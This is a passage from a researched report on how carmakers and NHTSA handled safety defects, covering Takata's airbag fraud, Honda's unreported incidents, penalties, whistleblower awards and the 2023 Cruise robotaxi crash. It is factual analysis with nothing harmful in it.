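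He told the senior vice president of quality assurance and refused to attend any meeting about the limits. According to his notes, the vice president said that somebody else would give the presentation but did not say that anyone would correct the information. He then reported the matter to the head of human resources, as the company's governance rules required. He kept his name off the recall but could not stop it.

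In April Takata told NHTSA that some passenger-side inflators might be defective, and gave exact production dates. This was probably the recall he had objected to. In June 2014 the company admitted to carmakers that its records were too incomplete to show for certain which propellant batch had gone into which inflator, and several carmakers enlarged their recalls. If it was the same recall, he was right to distrust the production dates that defined it.

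### Takata's reply

Takata maintained that none of this manipulation was connected with the defects that led to the recalls. That claim is harder to accept for the PSDI-5, because carmakers recalled more than four million of these inflators in 2015 and 2016. Takata answered that the alterations on Schubert's list were not directly linked to the ruptures or to the particular inflators it had recalled.

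The company may be right on the narrow point. An inflator can fall short of a carmaker's specification in many ways without being about to explode, and one that passes every test when new can still become dangerous after ten summers in Florida. The guilty plea does not establish that honest reports would have exposed the effect of humidity. But Takata admitted hiding ruptures that occurred in tests. A carmaker that knew about them would have had a strong reason to ask about the propellant before buying millions of inflators, or at least to examine it when the first ones burst on the road.

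Takata admitted to a scheme that ran from 2000 through 2015, according to the Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion*. The plea undermined the company's other defence, that the most serious manipulation had taken place in 2000.

### A factory error for every recall

For years Takata blamed each group of ruptures on a mistake at a particular factory or machine. Each explanation justified a limited recall, and then an inflator not covered by it ruptured.

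| Recall or defect report | Takata's explanation at the time | Size in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Damp propellant from a few weeks of production in late 2000 | 3,940 Hondas |
| July 2009 | Tablets of low density from one press, up to February 2001 | About 440,000 Hondas |
| April 2013 | A press that failed to reject weak tablets, and damp propellant at another plant | Cars from at least five carmakers |
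| May 2015 | Years of heat and humidity, combined with differences in design and manufacture | About 34 million inflators, by Takata's estimate |

In February 2010 Honda expanded the 2009 recall to cover everything made on the suspect press. In April 2011 it recalled another 833,277 cars because it had lost track of about 2,400 replacement inflators and could not tell which cars had them.

The explanations were easy to believe because the factories were in a poor state. In 2002 Takata's plant in Monclova, Mexico, had six to eight times as many defects as the company's quality limit allowed. In March 2011, after a carmaker had received an inflator with a bad weld, a supervisor at the plant, Guillermo Apud, wrote to colleagues, "A part that is not welded = one life less." The next month he reported that someone had found chewing gum in an inflator.

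Takata stopped its worldwide safety audits from 2009 to 2011 to save money. In May 2011, the global safety director found loose propellant on the assembly line floor at the Monclova plant, and noted that his report would not go to headquarters in Tokyo. When he was due back in November, staff discussed what to tell him about the central safety committee, which the plant did not have. A superintendent suggested saying that the inflator managers were its members and offering the weekly staff meeting as evidence. The inflator quality manager worried this would not be convincing enough.

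Such factories could well have produced bad batches, and poor manufacturing probably did make some inflators burst sooner. The first known rupture, in a BMW in Switzerland in 2003, involved an inflator only 17 months old, which Takata thought contained too much propellant. The people who set the limits of the early recalls may therefore have believed those limits were right. At that stage, Takata seems partly to have failed to recognise the danger from ageing propellant, although it was also falsifying its tests. By 2013 at least one director no longer believed the limits were right, and he had told his superiors.

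### What Honda knew

Honda was Takata's largest customer, and 20 of the 28 people known to have been killed by the inflators in the United States were in Honda or Acura cars. Prosecutors treated carmakers as victims of Takata's fraud. Honda was a victim, but it also knew about ruptures in its own cars years before anyone else in the industry had much reason to worry.

In 2004 the airbag in a 2002 Accord ruptured in Alabama. Honda sent NHTSA an early warning report on it, one of 245 reports about deaths and injuries that year, and said that Takata had assured it the case was an anomaly. Two former Takata employees told the New York Times that Takata secretly tested 50 inflators from scrapyards after the rupture, that two of them cracked, and that executives then stopped the tests and ordered technicians to delete the data. Takata told the Senate staff that it had tested no scrapyard inflators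 in 2004. The company's published admissions do not resolve the contradiction.

In the first half of 2007, airbags ruptured in three 2001 Honda Civics. Honda told Takata about the ruptures and reportedly settled with the victims. In September, Takata shared its theory that damp propellant was the cause. Honda did not recall any cars until November 2008, after Takata had run inconclusive tests, heard of another rupture and recommended a recall.

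It is hard to blame Takata's false data for those fourteen months. By the autumn of 2007, Honda knew that Takata's inflators had thrown metal at people in four of its cars, which was enough to determine that it had a safety defect, even without knowing the cause. If Honda had argued that it did not know which cars to recall, it would have been making much the same excuse that GM made about its ignition switch.

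In November 2009, after two drivers had died, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Honda's recalls had been prompt and broad enough. It closed the inquiry in May 2010, satisfied on both points. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on Takata Consent Decree and Fine* (2015) blamed Honda and Takata for misleading the agency in 2009 and drawing its attention away from the propellant. Honda had also been leaving many injury claims out of its early warning reports, so NHTSA's count was incomplete.

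There is no good evidence that Honda understood the problem with ammonium nitrate in those years. The 2010 slides suggest that it did not, since Takata was sending it invented figures and Honda wanted to buy the inflator. In late 2014 Honda extended its recall of driver-side inflators nationwide while Takata still insisted that the data did not justify it. Honda was at fault for acting slowly on the first ruptures, which amounted to delayed disclosure even though Takata was deceiving it about the tests.

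### What Takata kept from NHTSA

The criminal charge was wire fraud against customers. The evidence that Takata also misled the regulator comes mainly from its November 2015 settlement, more than a year before the plea.

NHTSA's consent order set out evidence that Takata had broken the five-day rule over the defect behind six recalls. Takata had also produced test reports with "selective, incomplete, or inaccurate data" and had failed to correct inaccurate information, including in a January 2012 presentation to the agency. The Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT Imposes Largest Civil Penalty in NHTSA’s History on Takata* (2015) dated the bad data back to at least 2009. According to IndustryWeek's *Takata Fined $200 Million over Faulty Airbags by US* (2015), the agency also accused Takata of making "the conscious decision" not to report two incidents.

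Takata admitted much less than NHTSA found. It conceded that it had not given the agency "certain information potentially relevant" to the defects in time, but said it had not believed then that it had to. It also admitted explaining some documents late. The Department of Transportation announced that Takata had admitted it "was aware of a defect but failed to issue a timely recall", but the order contains no such admission. Takata was facing lawsuits and a criminal investigation, and its lawyers evidently worded the admissions with both in mind.

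In February 2010, during the inquiry into Honda's recalls, Takata had also assured the agency in writing that it had supplied no other carmaker with inflators identical or substantially similar to those Honda had recalled. This may have been true of those exact driver-side parts. But other carmakers were using Takata inflators filled with ammonium nitrate, and by the end of 2014 ten companies had recalled cars.

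NHTSA also missed chances to act. When Takata reported the passenger-side defect in 2013, the agency did not reopen its inquiry. It began a full investigation only in June 2014, after learning of six ruptures in Florida and Puerto Rico. That November it demanded a nationwide recall of certain driver-side inflators, which Takata refused. In February 2015 it began fining the company $14,000 a day for incomplete answers. Takata replied that it had already handed over almost 2.5 million pages. According to the Department of Transportation (2015), Takata finally acknowledged a defect in May at the government's insistence.

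The November order carried a penalty of $200 million, the largest in NHTSA's history, but only $70 million was payable in cash, in instalments up to 2020. Takata would owe the rest if it broke the agreement. Some of the other terms were stricter than those prosecutors had set for Toyota and GM. According to NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2015), Takata had to appoint a chief safety officer who reported directly to its board. It also had to pay for a monitor chosen by NHTSA, give the monitor unrestricted access to its documents, and let employees speak to the monitor without fear of retaliation. For the first time, NHTSA also used a power from the TREAD Act to speed up repairs, ordering carmakers to fix the most dangerous cars first.

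### The criminal case and the bankruptcy

Takata pleaded guilty in February 2017, and Judge George Caram Steeh sentenced it to pay $1 billion. Only $25 million of this was a fine. Another $125 million went into a fund for injured people who had not yet settled with the company. The remaining $850 million went into a fund for carmakers' recall costs, which comes to about $13 for each of the 67 million inflators recalled in the United States. Takata also received three years' probation and had to pay for an independent monitor.

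Prosecutors gave Takata credit for cooperating but refused it the kind of deferred prosecution agreement that Toyota and GM had received, because the fraud had lasted about 15 years, involved executives and endangered drivers and passengers.

A grand jury had also indicted three Takata executives in December 2016. Shinichi Tanaka, Hideo Nakajima and Tsuneo Chikaraishi were each charged with conspiracy and five counts of wire fraud. Nobody at Toyota or GM had faced charges like these. But all three executives were Japanese citizens living in Japan. Years later they had still not stood trial in the United States, and no court has tested the allegations against them.

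In June 2017 Takata filed for bankruptcy in Japan and the United States. Key Safety Systems, a Chinese-owned American supplier, bought most of the business the next year. Carmakers had to pay most of the cost of the recalls, including the cost of replacing inflators they had bought based on false reports.

### Cars still on the road

Carmakers needed tens of millions of new inflators, and at first many came from Takata. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Takata Recalls* (2016) found that by March 2016 about 61% of the replacements installed were Takata ammonium nitrate inflators. At least 2.1 million of these had no desiccant and would have to be replaced again. Four carmakers were selling new cars with such inflators or planned to. NHTSA defended the temporary repairs by arguing that new inflators were safer than old ones that had spent years in heat and damp. That was reasonable while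 parts were scarce, but many owners never came in for the first repair, and now they would need a second.

Some owners were hard to reach. A 2002 Accord that crashed in Kentucky in 2022 had been under recall since 2011, and Honda had tried more than 300 times to contact its owner, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022).

In September 2024 NHTSA confirmed the 28th American death, the latest in its published count. The driver had died in Alabama in 2018, and the agency acted on new information from Honda, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Agency Reports 28th Takata Air Bag Inflator Death Since 2009* (2024). Since a death can take six years to reach the official total, 28 may be too low. Worldwide, Carrier Management (2024) counted more than 30 deaths and over 400 injuries.

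More than 4.8 million American vehicles still had unrepaired Takata airbags, down from 6 million two years earlier, according to data from the vehicle-history company CARFAX that Dealership Guy reported in 2026. In February 2026, Chrysler's parent company told the owners of about 225,000 unrepaired vehicles not to drive them, according to CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues 'Do Not Drive' Warning for 225,000 Vehicles* (2026).

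Carmakers are still recalling cars with Takata inflators. In November 2026 Honda recalled 810,592 cars sold or registered in hot, humid states and territories, mostly Civics, CR-Vs and Accords from 2012 and 2013. NHTSA again said that heat and humidity can degrade the propellant, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Honda recalls 810,000 cars over airbag issue* (2026). Potter, in *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk*, adds that Toyota recalled another 314,029 American vehicles at about the same time. Both companies acted on tests of ageing inflators and knew of no ruptures in these cars.

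According to EconoTimes' *Honda Recalls 810,592 U.S. Vehicles in Takata Inflator Action* (2026), the inflators in Honda's recall contain a desiccant, or drying agent. This is plausible because Takata had agreed to recall, by the end of 2019, all its front inflators that lacked one. Regulators had left most inflators with a desiccant in cars while monitoring how they aged. One such replacement inflator had already exploded in a 2004 Honda Odyssey and injured the driver's arm. Honda then recalled about 1.2 million vehicles with similar replacements, the Associated Press reported. A desiccant can absorb only so much water, so in the hottest and dampest places it may have delayed the problem without preventing it.

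## Fines, audits and whistleblower rewards since 2014

After the GM and Takata recalls, the US government tried several ways to find out what carmakers knew. NHTSA fined companies more heavily and made some of them pay for outside audits. Congress offered employees a share of the penalties their information led to. These measures have revealed a good deal, but it is much harder to show that they have made companies report defects sooner.

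### Honda's missing reports

In 2013 GM sent NHTSA 1,716 early warning reports of deaths and injuries, Toyota sent 1,774 and Honda sent 28. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) pointed out the disparity in a letter to the agency on 15 October. Honda had also settled with the family of Ashley Parham, whom a Takata airbag killed in Oklahoma in 2009, without filing an early warning report of her death.

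NHTSA ordered Honda to explain its reporting, and Honda's *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014) disclosed 1,729 incidents of death or injury that the company had left out of its reports since 2003. Honda had filed 1,144 reports over the same period, according to Latin Post's *Honda Recall 2014* (2014), so it had omitted about 60% of the total.

Honda's law department kept a computer file on each serious claim, with one field for the date of a written claim and another for the date of a spoken one. Carmakers have to report only written claims, so the reporting system selected only files with a date in the "written" field. But many claims began with a telephone call and were later put in writing. If nobody went back to add the written-claim date, the claim never reached NHTSA. These omissions and some faulty codes for vehicle parts accounted for 431 of the missing incidents.

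Honda left out the other 1,298 because of how it read the rule. A maker must report a "notice received" that blames a death or injury on a possible defect. Honda did not count a police report as "received" if its own investigator had obtained it. In its consent order with NHTSA, the company admitted that this reading was incorrect. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety said it strained credulity that a sophisticated company could make so many data-entry errors, though by Honda's own count three-quarters of the omissions had not been data-entry errors.

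Some evidence suggests that Honda did not plan to hide the deaths. Fortune's *Honda admits under-reporting serious U.S. accidents since 2003* (2014) reported that the missing incidents included eight Takata ruptures, with one death and seven injuries. Yet in September 2009 Honda had given NHTSA the details of Parham's death in a separate list of ruptures, and it supplied a longer list in December 2011. A company trying to conceal these cases is unlikely to have sent the lists. The omissions look more like a failure to pass information from the lawyers who had the files to the office that wrote the reports.

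Honda has a weaker excuse for the later years. An employee noticed in 2011 that the date field might be making the reports inaccurate, and apparently nobody followed up. In January 2012 NHTSA's staff compared Honda's list of ruptures with its early warning reports, found that some ruptures were missing from the reports, and called the company several times. Honda agreed to investigate but never reported back. NHTSA took no enforcement action for more than two years.

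Honda eventually assigned the investigation to the law firm Bowman and Brooke, which learned at the outset that Honda's law department already knew some files were not getting through. The firm was already working for Honda, much as Valukas's firm had been working for GM.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) announced two penalties of $35 million each against Honda, the maximum for each series of violations. The penalty for failing to report deaths and injuries came to about $20,000 per unreported incident. The other was for failing to report warranty claims, an omission that may have mattered just as much. Honda had left out repairs it made under "customer satisfaction" campaigns or as goodwill, and a carmaker's quiet repairs of a defect would be likely to appear among them.

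Honda also had to write new procedures, train its staff every year and pay for two outside audits of its reports. It had to make the audit results public and could not withhold any part of them as legally privileged. Neither Toyota nor GM had accepted that condition for its monitor's work.

### Fiat Chrysler could not say how many

In July 2015 Fiat Chrysler accepted a $105 million penalty over its handling of 23 recalls. That September it admitted that it had also failed for years to send NHTSA complete early warning data, according to Automotive Fleet's *FCA Fined $70M for Regulatory Reporting Lapses* (2015). That failure led to another $70 million penalty in December.

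NHTSA's *Amendment to July 24, 2015 Consent Order* (2015) attributes the omissions in Fiat Chrysler's reports to the regulator mainly to faulty coding. The company's reporting system did not recognise when reportable information had come in or changed, and nobody had updated it to include the company's new brands. The omissions covered deaths, injuries, property damage, customer complaints, warranty claims and field reports, and they went back to 2003, when the reporting began.

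When Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay the fine, an outside auditor was still working out the number of unreported deaths and injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fiat Chrysler to pay $70 million fine to U.S. government* (2015). The company said it was confident that it had identified and dealt with every safety issue. That may have been true, since its engineers could have seen claims that its reporting system missed, but the reports are meant to keep NHTSA from having to rely on a carmaker's assurances.

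Fox Business' *Fiat Chrysler Slapped with $70 Million Fine* noted that NHTSA had penalised five companies over early warning reports in 14 months: Fiat Chrysler, Ferrari, the motorcycle maker Triumph and two makers of specialist vehicles. These cases are good evidence that penalties and audits can fix a failing reporting system. They don't show that the missing reports would have led to earlier recalls, because that depends on what NHTSA does with the reports it gets.

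### What NHTSA did with the reports it had

After the GM recall, the Transportation Department's inspector general audited the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (DOT OIG, 2015) reports that the director of NHTSA's defects office told auditors the office relied on the "honor system". The office had the power to inspect carmakers' records for missing reports but had never used it. According to the audit, staff requested the documents behind a carmaker's figures about 23 times a year from 2006 to 2009 and four times a year from 2010 to 2014.

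The figures were also hard to interpret. Makers sort incidents into 24 categories, but an average vehicle can have more than 15,000 components. A fault in an airbag part inside a seat could go under airbags, seats or the electrical system. NHTSA's analysts declined to advise makers that asked which category to choose. Staff said some companies avoided the word "fire" in field reports and wrote "strange odor" instead.

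GM and NHTSA's contractors scattered the evidence about GM's ignition switch by filing similar reports under different categories. In March 2005 GM reported that an employee's knee had hit the key holder in a Cobalt and stalled the car, and it filed the report under "Engine and Engine Cooling". It filed a nearly identical report on another model under "Electrical", and a bulletin about keys that turned too easily under "Steering". When the driver of a Saturn Ion complained in 2003 that a knee had switched off the engine at 65 mph, NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches.

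NHTSA had enough information to act on. In 2007, one of its screeners was told to monitor the Cobalt's airbags. The screener left in 2008, and the head of the division did not reassign the task. In 2011, NHTSA staff compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems, and the Cobalt ranked second for incidents with injuries and fourth for those with deaths.

NHTSA had statistical tests meant to pick out dangerous vehicles, but it had not worked out what the counts would look like if nothing were wrong. Some models will come out high by chance, so without that baseline an analyst cannot tell whether a high count is a warning. One of the tests also gave different answers when staff ran it again on the same data, which its developer said should not happen. Managers did not regard this as a problem, and the staff who interpreted the results had no training in statistics.

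NHTSA relied most on owners' complaints, and one employee read all of them first. In 2014 he had about 330 to read every working day, while other duties took up half his time. In an eight-hour day, this would leave about 45 seconds for each complaint. He passed about one in ten to more specialised screeners, with no guarantee that anyone would look at the rest again.

These findings weaken the case for simply demanding more data from carmakers. If Honda had filed all its reports, most would have added to data that NHTSA's investigators considered of little use. Individual accounts are more valuable than totals. The staff rated detailed field reports the best of the early warning material because a technician's explanation can give investigators a specific fault to look for.

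### More staff, but not more investigations

Another audit in 2018 found that NHTSA did not check the repair rates carmakers reported for their recalls, although it could, and that it had not followed its own procedures for low repair rates in the earlier Takata recalls (Safe Home Alabama, *OIG Report on NHTSA Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls*). DOT OIG (2018) made six recommendations, and NHTSA fully agreed with three.

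NHTSA reorganised its defects office, and between 2016 and 2021 the office's main divisions grew from 54 staff to 88. The Department of Transportation inspector general's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) found that the divisions were still missing nearly all their deadlines. NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an investigation, in 120 days. In the auditors' sample from 2018 and 2019, these evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days. The next stage, an engineering analysis, has a target of 365 days and had taken an average of 1,001.

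The preliminary evaluations in a smaller sample from 2021 had been open for only 296 days on average. Half of the eight investigations in the sample were still unfinished when the auditors did the count, so the final average was bound to be higher.

NHTSA staff blamed delays on the volume of correspondence and the time carmakers took to answer questions. They also said they wanted to keep good working relationships with manufacturers. When NHTSA denied a petition for an investigation, managers wanted time to word the refusal tactfully. One petitioner waited 695 days for a refusal, although the law required a decision within 120.

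With all the extra staff, the office opened about 17 preliminary evaluations a year, compared with 18 before. This does not necessarily mean the extra staff achieved little, because carmakers often agree to a recall after an informal discussion, and an office that persuades them early will open fewer investigations. That makes its records of those discussions important, and they were poor. Of the possible defects it had logged, 41% lacked the score meant to decide which to pursue first, including some that involved fires and fuel leaks.

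NHTSA agreed with ten of the audit's 12 recommendations and partly with another. The inspector general has since published little on the agency. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) for April to September 2025 lists 24 audits, one of them on NHTSA. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) for the next six months lists none on NHTSA.

### A share of the penalty

In December 2015 Congress passed the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act. It lets NHTSA pay an employee or contractor of a carmaker, parts supplier or dealer whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The reward is between 10% and 30% of what the government collects.

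If the company has an internal reporting system that protects staff from retaliation, employees must normally use it first. But they can go straight to NHTSA if they reasonably expect retaliation or reasonably believe that the company already knows about the problem. An engineer at Toyota in 2009 or GM in 2012 could probably have skipped the internal step on the second ground.

If the Act had existed when GM's engineers traced the airbag failures to the ignition switch, a GM employee who told NHTSA could have received up to $10.5 million (30% of the $35 million penalty), a strong incentive to report the defect. The $900 million that GM later paid under its deferred prosecution agreement would probably not have counted, because the charges came under general criminal law and the reward applies to penalties under the vehicle safety law.

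Whistleblower rewards cannot expose a hazard that nobody has recognised. Nobody could have claimed one in 2005 for reporting that the Cobalt's key disabled the airbags, because none of the engineers dealing with the switch had made the connection. Rewards should help most with falsification, because the people who alter test results know they are doing it and their colleagues often know too. Takata's engineers complained to their managers in memos for years, and any of them could have sent the same memo to NHTSA.

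### Kim Gwang-ho and the Theta II engine

The one public test of the Act involves Hyundai and its affiliate Kia. Some of their Theta II petrol engines contained metal debris from manufacturing that could block oil flow to the bearings. Without enough oil, the bearings wear out, and the engine can seize while the car is moving or, in some cases, catch fire. Hyundai recalled about 470,000 Sonatas in the United States because of this defect in September 2015.

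Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea for about 25 years, worked on quality and came to believe that the company was hiding safety defects and that the 2015 recall was too narrow. In August 2016 he flew to Washington and gave NHTSA internal documents. He also went to the South Korean authorities. Hyundai dismissed him that November for disclosing trade secrets, and a South Korean government commission later ordered the company to take him back.

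In March 2017 Hyundai and Kia recalled about 1.2 million more vehicles in the United States. In May the South Korean government ordered them to recall about 240,000 vehicles over other defects that Kim had reported. The same month, NHTSA began investigating whether the American recalls had been prompt and broad enough.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration settled with Hyundai and Kia in November 2020. It alleged that they had recalled 1.6 million vehicles too late and had given it inaccurate information about the recalls. Hyundai's penalty was $140 million and Kia's was $70 million. The companies had to pay $81 million of the total in cash and spend $56 million on safety improvements, such as a testing laboratory in the United States. They would owe the rest only if they broke the agreement. Kia denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid a long legal fight.

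In November 2021 NHTSA awarded Kim more than $24 million, its first award under the Act. The award was 30% of $81 million, the highest share the law allows, so the agency evidently valued his information. No second award seems to have become public by the end of 2024.

It is hard to know how much he sped up the recalls. Owners were already complaining about seized engines, and Hyundai might have widened the recall anyway. But NHTSA could learn from his documents what the company's own staff had concluded about the cause, which it could not learn from complaints. The agency had lacked this kind of information when it asked Ford about stalling in the 1980s.

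The reward cannot have been much of an incentive to Kim at the time. The Act was eight months old when he flew to Washington, and NHTSA had not written the rules for applying it. Congress had set a deadline of June 2017, but NHTSA did not finish the rules until December 2024. They explain how to submit information and claim an award, and how the agency will judge exceptions to the requirement to report internally. Before then, an engineer thinking of risking a career had only the statute and Kim's example to go by. Kim had lost his job within three months and waited more than five years for the money.

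### "Speak Up for Safety"

In April 2014, at the height of the ignition switch scandal, GM set up its own reporting programme for employees, "Speak Up for Safety". GM invites staff to report possible hazards in its vehicles or workplaces and promises to recognise those who do. The company also appointed a vice president for vehicle safety and added 35 product investigators.

A reporting programme of this kind addresses the fear that had made Oakley, a GM employee, reluctant to push hard on safety. Mary Barra said he did raise concerns afterwards, but he is only one employee, and the country was watching how GM treated its staff in those months.

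GM carried out more than 80 recalls in 2014, covering about 30 million vehicles worldwide, far more than in a normal year. Some may have started with employees reporting problems. But GM was also reviewing old files under pressure from Congress, NHTSA and federal prosecutors, and any company doing that would have found a lot to recall. The total therefore doesn't show how much of the increase came from the programme and how much from the scandal.

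A reporting programme could be judged by how many employee reports led to a recall, how long each took to reach decision-makers, what happened to the careers of those who made them, and how often managers rejected a warning that later proved correct. These would be better tests than the number of reports, since a popular programme may collect mostly trivial complaints. Outsiders have very little of the information needed for these tests, and even GM's monitor had no authority to judge whether managers had decided correctly.

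NHTSA extended its own oversight of how GM handled possible defects, which was then due to run until May 2017 (Fortune, 2016). The agency also extended its supervision of Fiat Chrysler, which said the extension was meant to "facilitate continued communication" and did not reflect on its performance.

### The size of the fines

In 2014 NHTSA issued more than $126 million in civil penalties, exceeding the total it had collected in its previous 43 years. The Obama administration asked Congress to raise the cap on penalties for a related series of violations from $35 million to $300 million. Congress raised it to $105 million in December 2015, and adjustments for inflation had brought it to nearly $140 million by 2025.

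For a large carmaker this is still a modest sum. In 2007 Toyota's staff congratulated themselves on saving more than $100 million by persuading NHTSA to accept a recall of floor mats alone. A penalty of that size does little to deter a company that expects to save as much on one recall and doubts that it will be caught. Lawsuits, damage to its reputation and the risk of prosecution probably matter more.

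The announced totals also overstate what companies pay.

| Company and date of order | Announced penalty | Payable in cash |
|---|---|---|
| GM, May 2014 | $35 million | $35 million |
| Honda, December 2014 | $70 million | $70 million |
| Fiat Chrysler, July 2015 | $105 million | $70 million |
| Takata, November 2015 | $200 million | $70 million |
| Fiat Chrysler, December 2015 | $70 million | $70 million |
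| Hyundai and Kia, November 2020 | $210 million | $81 million |
| Ford, November 2024 | $165 million | $65 million |

In the two most recent orders, less than 40% of the penalty was cash. This is defensible because money spent on a testing laboratory may do more for safety than money sent to the Treasury, and a suspended penalty gives the company a reason to comply. But the government pays whistleblowers out of what it collects, so a small cash portion also reduces the reward that future whistleblowers can expect.

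Ford's order concerned rear-view cameras that could fail and leave the driver with a blank or distorted picture. Ford recalled more than 600,000 vehicles over the cameras in 2020. NHTSA alleged that Ford had acted too late and had then given the agency incomplete or inaccurate information about its recalls. Ford must pay for an outside monitor for at least three years and review all its recalls from the previous three years to see whether they covered enough vehicles.

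Ford must also spend $45 million on better ways of finding defects, including a system for tracing which parts went into which car. Such a system would have spared Honda the huge recall it made in 2011 because it had lost track of some replacement inflators.

The order came two months before a change of government. In late February 2025 NHTSA lost 4% of its staff, including several people who worked on automated vehicle safety, according to the law firm Reinhart's *As Recalls Slow & Rulemaking Stalls*. Investigations and recalls were falling at the time, though the firm thought it hard to say why. But enforcement had not stopped. Another law firm, Foley & Lardner, counted more than 30 investigations that NHTSA had opened or upgraded since January 2025.

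Criminal enforcement of the reporting law remains rare. Between April and September 2025, the inspector general's office referred 109 investigations of all kinds to prosecutors. Its list of referrals includes one for violations of the TREAD Act. A referral is only a request that prosecutors consider a case.

### What recall statistics can and cannot show

Business school researchers have tried to measure delay across hundreds or thousands of recalls, which could in principle show whether the bigger fines and rewards have worked.

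*Hiding in the Herd*, a study by Mukherjee and colleagues, examined 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013. The researchers suspected that companies delayed recalls until a competitor had announced one, so that their own would attract less attention. They found that 73% of the recalls fell into clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained a first recall followed by seven or eight others. The first company's share price drop was as much as 67% larger than those of the companies that followed.

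The share prices give executives a real reason to wait, whether or not any of them acts on it. The clusters are weaker evidence. Recalls averaged one every five or six days over the whole period, so about six would fall in any 34 days even if companies paid no attention to one another. Recalls also became much more common over the decades, and carmakers that buy the same faulty part tend to issue recalls at about the same time for good reasons. To show that a company held back an announcement, someone would need to know when it was ready to make one.

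Astvansh, Ball and Josefy compiled a dataset of recall decisions that draws on the chronologies in carmakers' recall filings. Researchers can use the dates to calculate how long each stage took and compare companies, or the years before and after a change in the law.

Carmakers write the chronologies they give NHTSA themselves. In January 2010, Toyota gave the agency false dates for the sticking pedals, and a researcher who relied on them would have recorded a quick response. Companies that write the most honest chronologies can therefore appear the slowest to respond.

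Every study of this kind also leaves out the defects that companies never disclosed. A 2012 study of GM's delays would have missed the ignition switch defect, because GM had not yet recalled the cars. Once it did, the recall would have counted as one of the longest delays on record, and GM would have appeared to be getting worse in the year it started to disclose more. If a company instead gets better at hiding its worst defects, its average delay gets shorter, because those defects drop out of the figures.

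## Crash data from automated driving: Cruise and Tesla

Many of the earlier disputes lasted for years because nobody had a good record of the crash. An automated car films its surroundings and logs its own movements, so a record now usually exists, but the maker often has it first and sometimes has the only copy. After the 2006 Cobalt crash in Wisconsin, the sheriff's office could give investigators the data from a recorder still in the car. After a robotaxi crash in San Francisco in 2023, staff at Cruise, a GM subsidiary, had the full video by the next morning, but regulators had to wait for Cruise to show it to them.

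### The crash-reporting order

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, under a "standing general order". The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must keep paying attention.

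A company has five calendar days to report a serious crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A crash is serious if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash is also serious if a vehicle has to be towed. Companies have to report less serious crashes of these systems monthly, in most cases only if they expect the damage to exceed $1,000. They don't have to report less serious crashes of Level 2 systems.

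The reporting period here begins when the company receives notice of a crash, rather than when it determines, or should have determined, that it has a safety defect, as under the older five-day rule. The company therefore cannot gain time by studying whether anything is wrong with the car. NHTSA also defined "notice" broadly, as information from any source and in any form, including news stories and reports from the vehicle itself, whether or not the company has verified it. Honda's old argument that it had not "received" police reports obtained by its own investigator would fail under this definition.

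The order does less to establish what happened in the crash. The company's own staff write the narrative, and the company can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of it from the public as confidential business information. If the company receives materially new information about a serious crash, it must update the report by the middle of the following month. Penalties for late, incomplete or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to NHTSA's usual cap for a related series of violations. NHTSA issued the order in April 2025, and it expires three years later.

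NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) required Cruise to report its San Francisco crash within a day and update the report after 10 and 30 days. The law firm Sidley wrote in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the next version, from 2025, "significantly eases" some of the order's duties.

### What Cruise's staff knew by morning

The fullest account of the crash and its aftermath is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired that October. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators.

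At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against the light, and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car drove on for about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph with the woman underneath. The software allowed it to travel up to 100 feet to find a place to stop, but it stopped sooner because it detected that something was interfering with a wheel.

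One of the contractors Cruise sent to the scene saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the car. Contractors took more than 100 photographs and videos, which were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. Nobody at headquarters seems to have concluded from them that night that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

Cruise's managers were busy with early news reports that blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan. "We are under siege," one government affairs executive wrote to another. Within minutes of the crash Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first but ended before the robotaxi dragged her. Shortly after midnight the communications team drafted a statement for reporters that they did not know was wrong, saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

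The full 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until it had processed all the car's other data, more than four hours later. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked out without the video that the car had moved on after the collision. He used data the car had sent to a remote assistance centre in Arizona, and at 3:45 a.m. he reported the movement in a chat channel with 77 staff. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed, and the senior leadership discussed it at 6:45.

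The warning took about three hours to get from an engineer to the top of the company. At GM, senior executives did not hear about the ignition switch for years.

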